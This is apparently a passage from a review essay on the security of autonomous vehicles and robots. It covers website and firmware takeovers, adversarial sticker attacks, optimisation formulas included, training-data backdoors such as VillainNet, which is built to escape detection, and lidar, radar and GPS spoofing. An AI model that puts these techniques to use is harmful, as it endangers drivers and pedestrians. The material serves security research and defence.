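Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reports that the team got around the fix by finding new flaws and bypassing the code signing, and again took control of the car's electronic control units. *Over-the-Air*, a later technical paper on this research, describes a route from the browser to the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot uses trained models, but the researchers didn't have to fool any of them to reach that computer.

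The other two car cases involved no attack on a car's own software. *Hacking Kia cars made after 2013 using just their license plate* (Paganini, 2024) reports that in June 2024 Neiko Rivera, Sam Curry, Justin Rhinehart and Ian Carroll found flaws in a website for Kia dealers. The flaws let them take over a car's remote functions in about 30 seconds, starting from its number plate. *Hackers Could Have Remotely Controlled Kia Cars Using Only License Plates* (Lakshmanan, 2024) reports that the flaws affected almost all Kias made after 2013, and that a car with the right hardware was exposed even if its owner had never subscribed to Kia's online service. An attacker could have tracked a car, unlocked it and started the engine. Kia fixed the flaws in about two months, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate*, and nobody was known to have exploited them, according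 to SC Media's *Researchers hacked Kia cars armed with only license plate numbers*.

Five months after the Kia discovery, Curry and another researcher, Shubham Shah, did something similar to Subaru. *Hacking Subaru* explains that a website for Subaru's employees would reset a staff member's password without confirming who was asking. The site's second login check ran only in the visitor's browser, where the visitor could remove it. The pair could then look up customers in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could also start, stop, lock or unlock those customers' cars and see where each car had been over the past year, to within five metres. They tried it on Curry's mother's car and, with permission, on a friend's. The friend received no notification that they had added a new user to her car.

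Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of Curry's report, and he published his account in January 2025. He more or less apologised for the dull method, since everyone who worked in security would already know the tricks. He was interested in how much power the site gave to ordinary employees. An 18-year-old employee in Texas could look up the billing details of a car in California as part of their routine work, and Curry thought a system that depended on so much trust would be very hard to secure.

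These website flaws exposed far more vehicles than the Tesla chain but gave an attacker much less control over each one. The attacker could send the commands that a phone app offers an owner, such as unlocking the doors, but could not steer. The flaws were also easier to repair, because Kia and Subaru could fix their own servers and so protect every car, even if its owner had never heard of the problem.

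The fourth case is a flaw in walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree, which researchers including Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected two four-legged models and two humanoids. Owners set up the robots' Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, and the robots protected the setup messages with encryption keys that Unitree had written into the software. Anyone who had the keys could pose as a legitimate user. A command injection flaw in the setup program, like the one in the Jeep's navigation software, then gave the attacker complete control.

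Makris and Finisterre warned that a captured robot could use its own Bluetooth to find and infect others nearby, much like the car worm that Miller and Valasek had imagined. That would let an attack spread despite Bluetooth's short range. How easily this would happen is uncertain. The researchers' published attack only rebooted a robot, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a public record of the flaw, includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation only as a proof of concept and marks the flaw as not automatable.

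Unitree handled the reports badly. The researchers contacted the company in May 2025, and by July it had stopped replying. After they went public, it announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more ways to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid, one of which also started from Bluetooth. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* explains that the Bluetooth attack relied partly on Unitree's online service, which decrypted a robot's key for any logged-in customer without checking that the customer owned the robot. Unitree corrected the ownership check in July. But The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not confirm that any version of the robot's own software fixed the remaining flaws.

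No learned component mattered in any of the four cases. The attackers exploited bad password resets, missing ownership checks, unverified software and keys that were the same everywhere. A security engineer from 2005 would have recognised all of these flaws. The cases strongly support Miller's claim that securing these machines mostly requires people to apply what they already know.

The record of takeovers is weaker support for the claim that learned components add nothing new. A doctored sign might make a car drive through a junction without stopping, but it can't give anyone control of the car's computers, so a list of takeovers will contain only break-ins. People were also driving all the Kias and Subarus. If a car's perception system doesn't control braking, nobody can cause a crash by fooling it, so those cases are little evidence about robotaxis. All four cases were also demonstrations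 by researchers. They show what an attacker could have done with ordinary flaws, and the other camps offer the same sort of evidence for attacks with stickers and lasers.

### The argument from reach

Many security engineers give the most weight to how many machines one attack can affect. *State-of-the-art Security Attacks on Sensor-Rich Automated Vehicles* (Suo, Chen and Goggin, 2019) quotes Miller's remark that car hacking is "a tough way to hurt someone", then explains why driverless fleets might change that. An attacker who wants to harm one person has simpler methods than hacking. But a company's taxis probably all run the same software and share its vulnerabilities, so a fleet may attract criminals or governments who would never bother with a single car.

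Miller and Valasek ranked threats in roughly this way. According to *Securing Self-Driving Cars (one company at a time)*, Asnes's slides about the paper they released with their 2018 talk, they classed sensor jamming as a small-scale attack, while a long-distance attack could affect many vehicles at once. They told defenders to concentrate on long-distance, large-scale attacks.

The Subaru flaw shows why. One weak website gave access to connected cars in three countries, and an attacker could reach another car with another search on the same page. A person who alters a stop sign affects only the cars that pass it, must alter another sign to affect others, and can be seen doing it. A network attacker can also choose when to act, and could in principle stop every taxi in a city during the same rush hour. An intruder could use the command that lets a company pull over a malfunctioning car to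 do this, and Miller and Valasek had named the fleet-management service as a target.

But a fleet also shares its trained model, including the model's blind spots. The premise that Suo and colleagues use to explain the danger of shared software therefore applies to shared perception too. Someone who finds a pattern that fools one car can post it online, and anyone with a printer can then use it at other junctions.

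The reply is right that the weakness exists everywhere at once. But someone has to put the pattern in front of each car, while a network attacker can send a command to all of them remotely. That makes it hard for one person to attack a whole fleet with stickers, though not for a large group of pranksters in different cities. However, a robotaxi fleet tends to operate in a small area, where hundreds of cars may pass the same busy junction every day, so one sign could affect more of the fleet than the comparison with private cars suggests.

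Updates complicate the arguments on both sides. Musser and colleagues' third difference was that an attack may not work on other versions of a model, so a company that often retrains its network may unknowingly break a published attack. But this protection is unreliable, because retraining may also introduce a new weakness, and each new version goes to the whole fleet. The update service is also where a break-in could do the most damage to perception. An intruder who could send out a properly signed update could replace the network in every car, and so would not need to find a pattern that fools it.

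## The view that learned components fail in a new way

Four years before CISA's staff described AI as a type of software, Marcus Comiter told American policymakers in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that attacks on AI were "fundamentally different from traditional cyberattacks". Comiter was then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, and he wrote the paper for the university's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. The paper covers AI in general, including military systems and the filters that social networks use, but he often used the example of a self-driving car at a stop sign.

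### Comiter's thesis

Comiter argues that an ordinary attack exploits a mistake by a programmer or a user, while an attack on a trained model exploits a limit of the learning method. The attack can therefore succeed even if the model's engineers made no mistakes and nobody tampered with its data. Comiter adds that the attacker doesn't have to break into anything and sometimes doesn't need a computer. Because no line of code is wrong, the maker cannot fix the flaw with a patch.

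Comiter reasons that a model has only the patterns in its training examples to go on. Training pictures may show stop signs in sun and shade, day and night, and from many angles, but no finite set can show every arrangement of tape that a person could stick on a sign. An attacker can therefore always try something that training did not cover. Comiter adds that nobody fully understands what a neural network has learned. As a result, engineers may find it hard to tell whether someone is attacking a model or it is simply performing badly.

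Comiter compares this to a deception from the Second World War. Before D-Day, the Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German analysts looking for the shapes and markings of tanks took them for an invasion force. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, because the balloons had to look like tanks to a person, while a few marks on a stop sign may fool a model even though a person still sees a stop sign.

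In the Belfer Center paper, Comiter concedes that the two kinds of attack overlap in practice, because a conventional break-in often helps an attacker target the model. A thief who has a copy of the model or its training data can design an alteration much more easily, and an intruder who can change the training data can corrupt the model before anyone uses it. Good conventional security makes both of these harder. Lai and Spring at CISA would agree, but they dispute Comiter's view that a lot of risk remains after a company has secured its servers.

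### How an attacker finds the change

To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a picture that the model labels correctly and searches for the change that most raises the model's error, within a limit on the size of the change. If the change is going onto a real object, it also has to work as the camera moves and the light shifts. The attacker therefore averages the error over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. In symbols, the attacker chooses δ to

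maximise E_t [ J( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- x is the original picture, written as a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel.
- δ is the change, a small number to add to each entry in x.
- t is one set of viewing conditions, and t(x + δ) is the altered picture as the camera would record it under those conditions.
- f is the trained model, which turns a picture into a label.
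- y is the correct label, such as "stop sign".
- J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y.
- E_t is the average over many different viewing conditions.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest shift in any one pixel, and ε is the limit on it.

Engineers use the same J to train the model, adjusting the model to lower J while the pictures stay fixed. The attacker leaves the model fixed and adjusts the picture to raise J. Training depends on mathematics that gives the direction in which to change each number, and this mathematics works just as well for the attack.

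An attacker who has the model can compute those directions exactly. Comiter lists the options for attackers who don't have it. Someone with only the training data can build a copy of the model and attack that, since alterations that fool one model often fool another. Someone who can only see the model's answers can use them to guide the attack, and someone with none of these can use trial and error. These methods work less well than having the model itself. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on traffic signs, describes methods that rely on copies as inefficient and unreliable.

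### Ten thousand small changes

A very simple model shows how a faint change can have a large effect. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Every weight is 0.01 in size, though some are positive and some are negative. The attacker shifts each input by 0.02, up or down, whichever lowers the total. One shift moves the total by only 0.0002, but they all push the same way:

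10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

A picture that scored 1 now scores −1, and the model no longer detects a stop sign. If the inputs run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a shift of 0.02 is about five steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image, which most people would not notice.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided whether each input went up or down, the total would typically move by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. So a model can work well despite noise, grain and dirt and still fail when someone has chosen the pattern of changes. Engineers who test a model only on naturally messy pictures will not find this weakness, however many pictures they use.

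Real networks are not simple sums, so the example does not fully explain their failures. Ji and colleagues note that researchers still have no widely accepted account of why these changes work, more than a decade after the changes became well known in 2013. This gives some support to Comiter's claim that nobody can repair the flaw at its source, because researchers will find it hard to remove a cause they have not identified.

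### Stickers on a stop sign

Faint changes of this kind work best when the attacker can feed a digital file straight to the model. On a street, the camera may not pick them up, the printed colours may be slightly wrong, and the attacker cannot alter the scene behind the sign. In 2017 some researchers doubted that the attack would work at all in the physical world.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed black and white stickers that looked like graffiti, instead of trying to make the attack invisible. Drivers often see graffiti on signs and tend to ignore it. The paper appeared at a leading computer-vision conference in 2018, and Comiter cites it for his claim about tape on a stop sign.

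The team adapted the basic formula to suit a printer and a real sign. They chose δ to

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_i [ J( f( x_i + T_i(M·δ) ), y* ) ]

Here y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. The search lowers the model's error on that label, whereas the basic version raised its error on the right one. M is a mask, a grid of ones where the stickers go and zeros everywhere else. Each x_i is a different picture of the sign, and E_i is the average over all of them. Some of the pictures were photographs taken at various distances, angles and light levels, and the team made others by cropping and brightening existing ones. T_i bends and turns the sticker pattern to match the sign in that picture. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes, and this penalty replaces the fixed limit ε. NPS is a "non-printability score" that rises if the pattern uses colours a printer cannot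 reproduce.

To place the stickers, the team first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changes in only a few places. This identified the places where changes affected the model most, and the team then ran a second search with sticker-shaped masks over those places.

They tested the results on two classifiers they had built themselves. LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, classified 91% of its normal test pictures correctly, and GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs, classified 95.7% correctly. In the laboratory stage, they photographed the sign from fixed positions. In the field stage, they filmed the sign from a car driving towards it and checked frames from the video.

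Stickers on a real stop sign made LISA-CNN classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, as the team intended, in every laboratory picture and 84.8% of the video frames. Stickers also made GTSRB-CNN misclassify the sign in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames. A printed poster that covered the sign worked against LISA-CNN every time. To show that the method also worked on other objects, the team put one sticker on a microwave oven, and Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, labelled it a phone.

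These results are strong evidence that an attack can survive printing, distance and movement. They are weaker evidence about cars, because both sign classifiers were research models, and the camera car had a human driver and did not act on the labels. Classifying a sign is also easier than what a car's perception system has to do, because a classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene before identifying it.

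That difference mattered. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its finding in its title, and Eykholt and colleagues, who made the stickers, had shared their data to help with the work. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) likewise reports that the stop-sign stickers fooled a classifier but not the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper and that they had since extended their method to attack the detector YOLO, so the word "currently" in the 2017 title was sensible. Still, the episode shows that an attack that works on one kind of model may not work on another.

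Comiter overstated this evidence. He wrote that a few pieces of tape could turn a stop sign into a green light "in the eyes of a self-driving car", and that an attacker could paralyse a city's traffic with $1.50 worth of tape. In the study he cites, the model classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and it was not controlling a vehicle. The exaggeration weakens his estimate of the danger, but his account of the cause does not depend on it.

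Researchers have continued to find attacks of this type. The early stickers tend to cover the numbers or words on a sign, where drivers are likely to notice them. Ji and colleagues instead put their patches around the edge of the sign and trained a second network to match the patch to the sign's colour and texture. They attacked four kinds of sign-recognition network and report a success rate of up to 90%. They also photographed printed versions from different distances and angles. The models were newer than those of 2017 but were again research models outside a car, so the work is evidence that the weakness has persisted in this kind of network, but not that any particular vehicle on sale has it.

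*Adversarial camera stickers* instead put a pattern of dots on the camera. The attacker can then avoid altering each sign but needs physical access to the car. Needing that access removes much of the advantage Comiter saw in attacks that don't touch the machine.

### Stickers on the road

Tencent's Keen Security Lab, which had already broken into Teslas twice, tested a production system in 2019. CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot* identifies the car as a Tesla Model S 75. The abstract of Keen's paper, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, says the Autopilot computer was running software version 18.6.1 and the team had full administrator access to it.

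With that access, they took remote control of the steering. This was a conventional attack and would have worked however well the car's vision system worked. They also looked for ways to mislead the two Autopilot features that used cameras, wiper control and lane following. The steering attack and the stickers were separate experiments, and the stickers needed no control of the car when they took effect. CyberScoop's opening combines the two, as if a firmware flaw had let outsiders send the car into the wrong lane.

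The team turned on the wipers by putting a television in front of the windscreen and showing images of water to the camera. Tesla replied, according to Electrek, that this was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face" and not a safety or security issue.

The lane test was more serious. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that the team first found that the lane recognition had "good robustness". It coped with broken and partly hidden lines, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many of them. But a system that can follow a faint or broken line has to accept weak evidence of a line, and this seems to have made it easier to fool with marks that were not lines. Three small stickers on the road sent the car towards the oncoming lane.

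Tesla replied that the researchers had changed the physical environment around the car, according to The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*. The company did not consider the attack realistic, and it expected the driver to take over if the car misread the lane. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla praised the work but ruled it ineligible for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Experts similarly told the trade publication FreightWaves, in *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, that the trick raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

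Tesla's reply was reasonable for a Level 2 system, but it would not help a car with no driver. It also comes close to conceding Comiter's point, since Tesla was saying that the software had behaved as designed and the problem was in the road. Keen blamed the design, concluding that a self-driving car needs to recognise when a lane carries oncoming traffic, which Autopilot did not do. If Keen is right, an ordinary engineering check on where the car is allowed to go could be part of the remedy, even if the lane detector still makes the same mistake.

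The experiment also complicates the claim that such attacks need no hacking. Anyone could have laid the stickers, but Keen did its research with full access to the computer that ran the model. Comiter had allowed for this kind of access. Breaking into one car in a garage can help an attacker design a pattern that works on other cars without breaking into them.

Keen's 2019 result applies to one model of car and one version of its software, and Tesla has since rebuilt Full Self-Driving around a single network. The same stickers might have no effect on a current Tesla, but the experiment does not rule out that a new search would find others that work.

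### Attacks on training

Sticker attacks target a model that has already been trained. Poisoning, Comiter's other main type of attack, corrupts the training data or the training process so that the finished model has a weakness the attacker chose. In his example, someone who wants a face-recognition lock to admit Bob replaces some of the training pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob, so the lock learns to identify Bob as Alice.

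Crude poisoning makes a model perform worse, so its maker will probably notice. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) considers it unlikely that a model damaged in this way would reach production. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. *BadNets* (2017) demonstrated one on American traffic signs. The researchers copied ordinary training pictures, added a mark about the size of a Post-it note, such as a yellow square, to the bottom of each sign, and changed the labels. A network trained on both the original and altered pictures learned to connect the mark with the wrong label. In its last layers, the researchers found groups of artificial neurons that became active only when the mark was present, while the rest of the network did not respond to it.

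A backdoored sign-reading model and one fooled by Eykholt's stickers both misread a sign with something stuck to it. Eykholt's team had to search for a pattern that happened to work, but an attacker who plants a backdoor picks the pattern first and trains the model to respond to it, so the pattern can be as simple as a plain yellow square.

Most companies test a model before they use it, and researchers have developed tools that look for backdoors. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) attacked a type of model called a SuperNet, which takes much more work to test. A SuperNet is one large network that contains smaller ones, called subnetworks, which share its internal settings. Those in the study can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks. The computer can switch between subnetworks as conditions change. In the paper's example, a car uses a large, accurate subnetwork while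 driving slowly in a storm, then switches to a smaller, faster one when the sun comes out and the car speeds up.

An ordinary backdoor spreads to nearly all the subnetworks because they share their settings. When the team poisoned a SuperNet in the usual way, the trigger worked almost every time in every subnetwork they tried, so a defender could have found the backdoor by testing any one of them. Training only the target subnetwork on the poisoned pictures reduced the spread a little, but the backdoor still reached many others.

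VillainNet confines the backdoor by adding a measure of distance. At each step of training, the attacker picks the target subnetwork and another at random, and adjusts the shared settings to reduce

d × J_other + p × J_target

J_target measures how far the target is from giving the attacker's false label to a picture with the trigger. J_other measures how far the other subnetwork is from giving the same picture its correct label. The distance d runs from 0 for identical subnetworks to 1 for the most different pair, and p is a constant that the team set to 3. Training therefore teaches the target to give the false label when the trigger is present and teaches the others to give the correct one, and this training is stronger for subnetworks less like the target. The team tried measuring distance by the amount of computation, the arrangement of layers and the share of settings in common.

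The attacker needs a great deal of access. They must know the SuperNet's design and the rules by which the car chooses a subnetwork, and be able to change both the training data and the training process. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest three ways to get this access: publish a corrupted SuperNet for others to download, work inside the company, or infect its training servers with malware. The first is plausible because training a SuperNet can take more than a thousand hours of computing, so organisations often share finished ones.

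The paper's headline success rate is about 99%, which matches ordinary poisoning. The results on traffic signs were more mixed. When 10% of the training pictures contained a red square as the trigger, the success rate ranged from 75.0% to 99.3% in one SuperNet and from 94.7% to 99.6% in the other. Oygenblik and colleagues give averages of 88.6% and 96.4%, though the individual results in their table average slightly higher. The poisoned subnetworks still classified 94% to 96% of normal signs correctly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

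To estimate how hard the backdoor was to detect, the team sampled 1,000 subnetworks after each attack and counted how many showed it. They estimated that a defender who picks subnetworks at random would have to test 66 on average to find one that shows the backdoor. The number ranged from about 15 to 250, depending on the target and the measure of distance, compared with one after ordinary poisoning.

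Sixty-six tests are not many for a carmaker, which might need even fewer if it tested only the subnetworks the car uses. A backdoor confined to a few subnetworks is hard to find, but it is also unlikely to be active when the attacker wants it. However, the estimate assumes that the tester knows the trigger. The researchers knew what it looked like, so they could measure directly whether it worked. A defender does not know, and has to rely on detection tools that may miss a backdoor even in the right subnetwork.

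The team did not test any production system, and the stormy drive is only an illustration. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* found no case, in the press or in earlier research, of anyone poisoning a self-driving car's model. So there is much less evidence for this danger than for break-ins, which researchers have demonstrated repeatedly on cars that people own.

Attackers can plant a backdoor through dishonest employees, malware or corrupted downloads, which security teams already watch for, but the backdoor itself is less familiar. A programmer who suspects that a colleague has hidden something in a program can read the code, whereas nobody can read the millions of numbers in a network and find the ones that respond to a red square. A digital signature doesn't help if the company signed a model without knowing it was poisoned.

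Comiter also describes a form of poisoning that needs no intruder. An attacker who knows how a company gathers its data can alter the things the company is going to record. The pictures will then be misleading even if the company's equipment and storage are secure. The experiments on traffic signs don't show how much of a fleet's data someone would have to influence in this way, because the attackers in those experiments edited the data directly.

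### Spam filters and parsers

The obvious reply to Comiter is that such failures predate deep learning. Musser, Spring and colleagues pointed out that spammers have been evading filters for decades. A simple spam filter gives each word a score and adds up the scores, much as the model with 10,000 inputs does. A spammer who misspells suspicious words and pads the message with harmless ones shifts the total in the same way.

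A security engineer could add that hostile input is an even older problem. Attackers have always sent unexpected input to parsers, the parts of programs that break files or messages into pieces the program can use. Checkoway and colleagues took over a car with a doctored song and an overlong packet of data, and nobody called that a new kind of failure. On this view, a stop sign with stickers on it is another malformed input.

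The comparison fails when someone has to define "malformed." A parser's specification might set a maximum packet length, so everyone can agree that a program has a flaw if it accepts a longer packet.

The task of recognising a stop sign has no specification of that sort. Highway regulations set out the sign's shape and colour, but nobody has written a rule that separates every grid of pixels that shows a stop sign from every grid that doesn't. If anyone could, there would be no need to train a model. Engineers instead use labelled pictures and accept some errors. LISA-CNN got 9% of its test pictures wrong before anyone attacked it. Eykholt and colleagues treated 91% accuracy as good enough for a working classifier, but a parser that misread 9% of valid messages would never be released. Comiter similarly says that traditional security has clear definitions of vulnerabilities, even if the vulnerabilities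 themselves are hard to find.

This answer weakens the claim that deep learning changed everything, because a trained spam filter has no complete specification either. Musser and colleagues therefore seem to be right that the neural networks in today's cars fail in much the same way as older models did. If there is a difference in kind, it is between software that people write and software that they train, and it is decades old. The change is that trained software now helps to steer and brake cars.

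Some ordinary flaws don't break a specification either. The function in the Jeep that ran any command it received was doing what its designers intended, and the CAN bus wasn't designed to check who sent a message. The specification was bad in those cases, but once someone noticed, they could write the missing rule, such as "accept this command only from that computer", and a program could enforce it.

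Researchers can also write partial rules for a model. For example, a rule might require that changing each pixel by less than 0.02 never alters the label, and this can in principle be checked for a given picture. Such a rule would cover the faint changes in the linear example, but not Eykholt's stickers, which change a small part of the picture by a large amount. It also would not define which pictures show a stop sign.

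The only standard available for that is the judgement of a person who looks at the sign. The driver supplies this judgement in a Level 2 car, but nobody has that role in a Level 4 car. Tesla relied on the driver's judgement when it told Keen that the driver would take over.

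## The view that the physical world makes the difference

Many people who study sensors and control systems think the break with office computing came when software began to act on measurements of the physical world and to move machines heavy enough to injure people. They don't see machine learning as the main issue, because attackers can fool sensors that don't use it. For example, a GPS receiver contains no trained model, but someone with a transmitter can still make it report the wrong location.

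Part of their argument is that a lidar cannot check where a flash of light came from, whereas an office computer can require a password before it accepts a message. The lidar converts the light it receives into a number, which the software treats as a distance. A digital signature can prove that a reading came from the car's own radar and that nobody altered it on the way to the computer, but the signature will still be valid if the radar measured a false echo and got the distance wrong.

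IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* reports that a research group in Michigan used sound to make accelerometers give false readings. Accelerometers are chips that measure changes in speed, and cars use them to decide when to fire an airbag. The US Department of Homeland Security's emergency team for industrial control systems issued a public alert. Patrick McDaniel, a security researcher at Pennsylvania State University, rated the risk from this method as low. He thought the bigger problem was that devices throughout the industry accept their sensors' readings without checking them.

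The rest of the argument is about harm. A company can restore a corrupted file from a backup, but nobody can undo a collision. It can also usually switch a computer off while it investigates, whereas switching off a car at speed is dangerous.

*Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Anderson and Shumailov, 2021) argues that security engineers have seldom had to think about "the public", because they normally start by authenticating people. A robotaxi in Naples or Delhi can't authenticate every driver it meets, "let alone every elephant, dog or cow". When someone steps into the road with a raised hand, the car can only stop or creep forward sounding its horn. Near the Berkeley campus, a food-delivery robot kept bumping into Shumailov until he stepped off the pavement. Nobody had attacked the robot, and he had no way to tell it to stop. Anderson and Shumailov belong only partly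 to this camp, since much of their paper is about adversarial examples.

### How attackers jam and spoof four kinds of sensor

Besides spoofing a sensor, an attacker can jam it by drowning its real signal in noise. The details depend on how the sensor works.

Ultrasonic sensors, which help cars to park, send out a burst of sound too high for people to hear and time the echo:

distance = ½ × speed of sound × time

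Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so an echo that returns after 10 milliseconds means an obstacle 1.7 metres away. A jammer plays a loud, continuous sound at a similar pitch, so the sensor can no longer pick out the echo. A spoofer sends a short burst that arrives before the real echo. The sensor uses only the first echo it receives, so it reports the obstacle as closer than it is.

A car's radar sends out radio waves whose frequency climbs steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance to the object. A jammer fills the same band with noise. A spoofer copies the climbing pattern but shifts its timing, which changes the frequency difference and therefore the distance the radar measures.

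A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Those signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can jam them with noise. A spoofer broadcasts imitation signals, timed so that the receiver works out the wrong position.

Lidar uses the same formula as the ultrasonic sensor, but with the speed of light instead of the speed of sound. An echo from 5 metres away takes about 33 billionths of a second, and a false pulse that arrives 10 billionths of a second early makes the obstacle appear 1.5 metres too close. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that the sensor cannot distinguish a real echo from any other light that arrives while it is detecting. A jammer can therefore flood it with rapid pulses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under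 Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that this turns the point cloud, the lidar's three-dimensional map of reflections, into near-random noise. The false points are also statistically indistinguishable from real ones, so software that has only the point cloud can't simply delete them.

### The 2016 tests on a Tesla

*Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 paper by Yan, Xu and Liu, reported attacks on ultrasonic sensors, radar and cameras, the types of sensor that Tesla's Autopilot relied on. Yan and Xu were at Zhejiang University, and Liu was at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360.

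The ultrasonic tests had the most serious result. When the team jammed the sensors of a Model S that was parking itself or using Summon, which moves the car with the driver standing outside, the car failed to detect obstacles and hit them. The jammer had to be within 20 centimetres when the team ran it from a hobbyist's circuit board, and within 1 metre when they used a laboratory signal generator. When a person was driving, jamming from up to 10 metres away could stop the Tesla's parking system from detecting an obstacle. Jamming also stopped parking systems in Audi, Volkswagen and Ford cars from warning the driver.

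This result depended on how the sensors were designed to handle noise. The team tested eight stand-alone sensors in the laboratory and found two responses to jamming. Some sensors reported an obstacle at zero distance. Others treated the jamming as background noise and filtered out anything quieter, including the real echo, so they reported a clear path. The team believed the cars' sensors were the second type. A car with the first type would presumably not have moved, which is a nuisance but much safer than a collision.

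For the radar test, the Tesla stood still with the team's equipment on a cart 2 to 3 metres in front of it. The dashboard showed the cart as a car, which vanished whenever the team switched on the jammer and reappeared when they switched it off, whether or not Autopilot was on. Spoofing was harder because the radar transmits for only a small part of each cycle, but the team made the displayed distance change periodically.

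The researchers tested cameras only on a bench. A bright LED aimed at the lens blinded the camera completely, and a laser blinded it for about three seconds. A laser held within half a metre for a few seconds permanently damaged it.

The parking collisions are good evidence for the third view, because they involved a complete production car and the team didn't break into its software or need to fool a trained model. But they happened at parking speed, with the jammer almost touching the car. The radar test is weaker evidence, because an object disappearing from the dashboard of a stationary car doesn't show what the car would have done on a motorway.

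### Sixty false points

The Tesla tests did not include lidar. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) attacked the lidar perception of Baidu's Apollo. Their study connects the third view with the view that learned components fail in a new way.

Cao and colleagues wanted to make Apollo detect a nonexistent obstacle about 5 metres ahead. Earlier researchers had added at most 10 false points to a lidar's view. Cao's team added about 100 with a better laser set-up, and about 60 of these were reliable. All of them fell within a strip 8 degrees wide.

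The researchers first tried attacks that did not take into account the neural network that turns points into obstacles. They replayed recorded attacks, tried them at 100 different angles, and then generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each. Apollo never reported an obstacle. A real vehicle can produce up to a thousand points spread over a much wider angle, so the false points did not look much like a vehicle.

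The team then searched for an arrangement of points that would fool the network. They were allowed to rotate the group of false points, move it nearer or further away, and stretch its height, because a laser could make all these changes. The search tried to minimise

Σ (1 − P × O) × M

- Σ is a sum over the cells of a flat grid that Apollo lays over the road.
- O is the network's estimate of the probability that a cell belongs to an obstacle.
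- P is the network's confidence in the detection.
- M is a weight that is largest where the attacker wants the false obstacle.

The sum is smallest when the network assigns the highest confidence to an object at that spot. The search often got stuck on a poor arrangement, so the team restarted it from many positions. This raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3% across attacks with different numbers of points. With 60 points, the rate was about 75%. The network classified every successful false obstacle as a vehicle.

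In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made the car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. Another kept a car waiting at a traffic light after the light turned green.

The study gives some support to all three views. The attackers used a laser to change the car's input without touching its computer, a possibility that proponents of the third view emphasise. But the laser did nothing useful until they aimed the points at the weaknesses of a trained network, as Comiter would predict.

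Apollo also had a more ordinary flaw. It flattened the point cloud into a grid before giving it to the network, which lost information about height, and reflections from the road surface became part of the false obstacle. One obstacle that began with 20 injected points ended up with 283 points. Cao and colleagues suggested filtering out the ground reflections, which a programmer could do without retraining the network.

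The researchers acknowledged the limits of their results. They fired the laser indoors and added the false points to 30 seconds of data recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California. They had full knowledge of the network, and the simulator had no physics engine. They had not shown that anyone could keep a laser aimed at the lidar of a moving car.

A follow-up, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), removed one of these limits with an attack that needed no knowledge of the model. It also proposed a defence based on occlusion, the fact that a solid object hides whatever is behind it. Engineers can add this defence to a car without changing its trained model.

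### At road speed and against newer lidars

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues solved much of the aiming problem in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025. Their roadside device used an infrared camera to find a lidar and a motor to track it, and fired at it from up to 110 metres away. On a private road, the device hid a pedestrian from a lidar on the roof of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h.

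In attacks on a lidar whose only protection against false pulses was random timing, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs that distance to brake, not counting reaction time.

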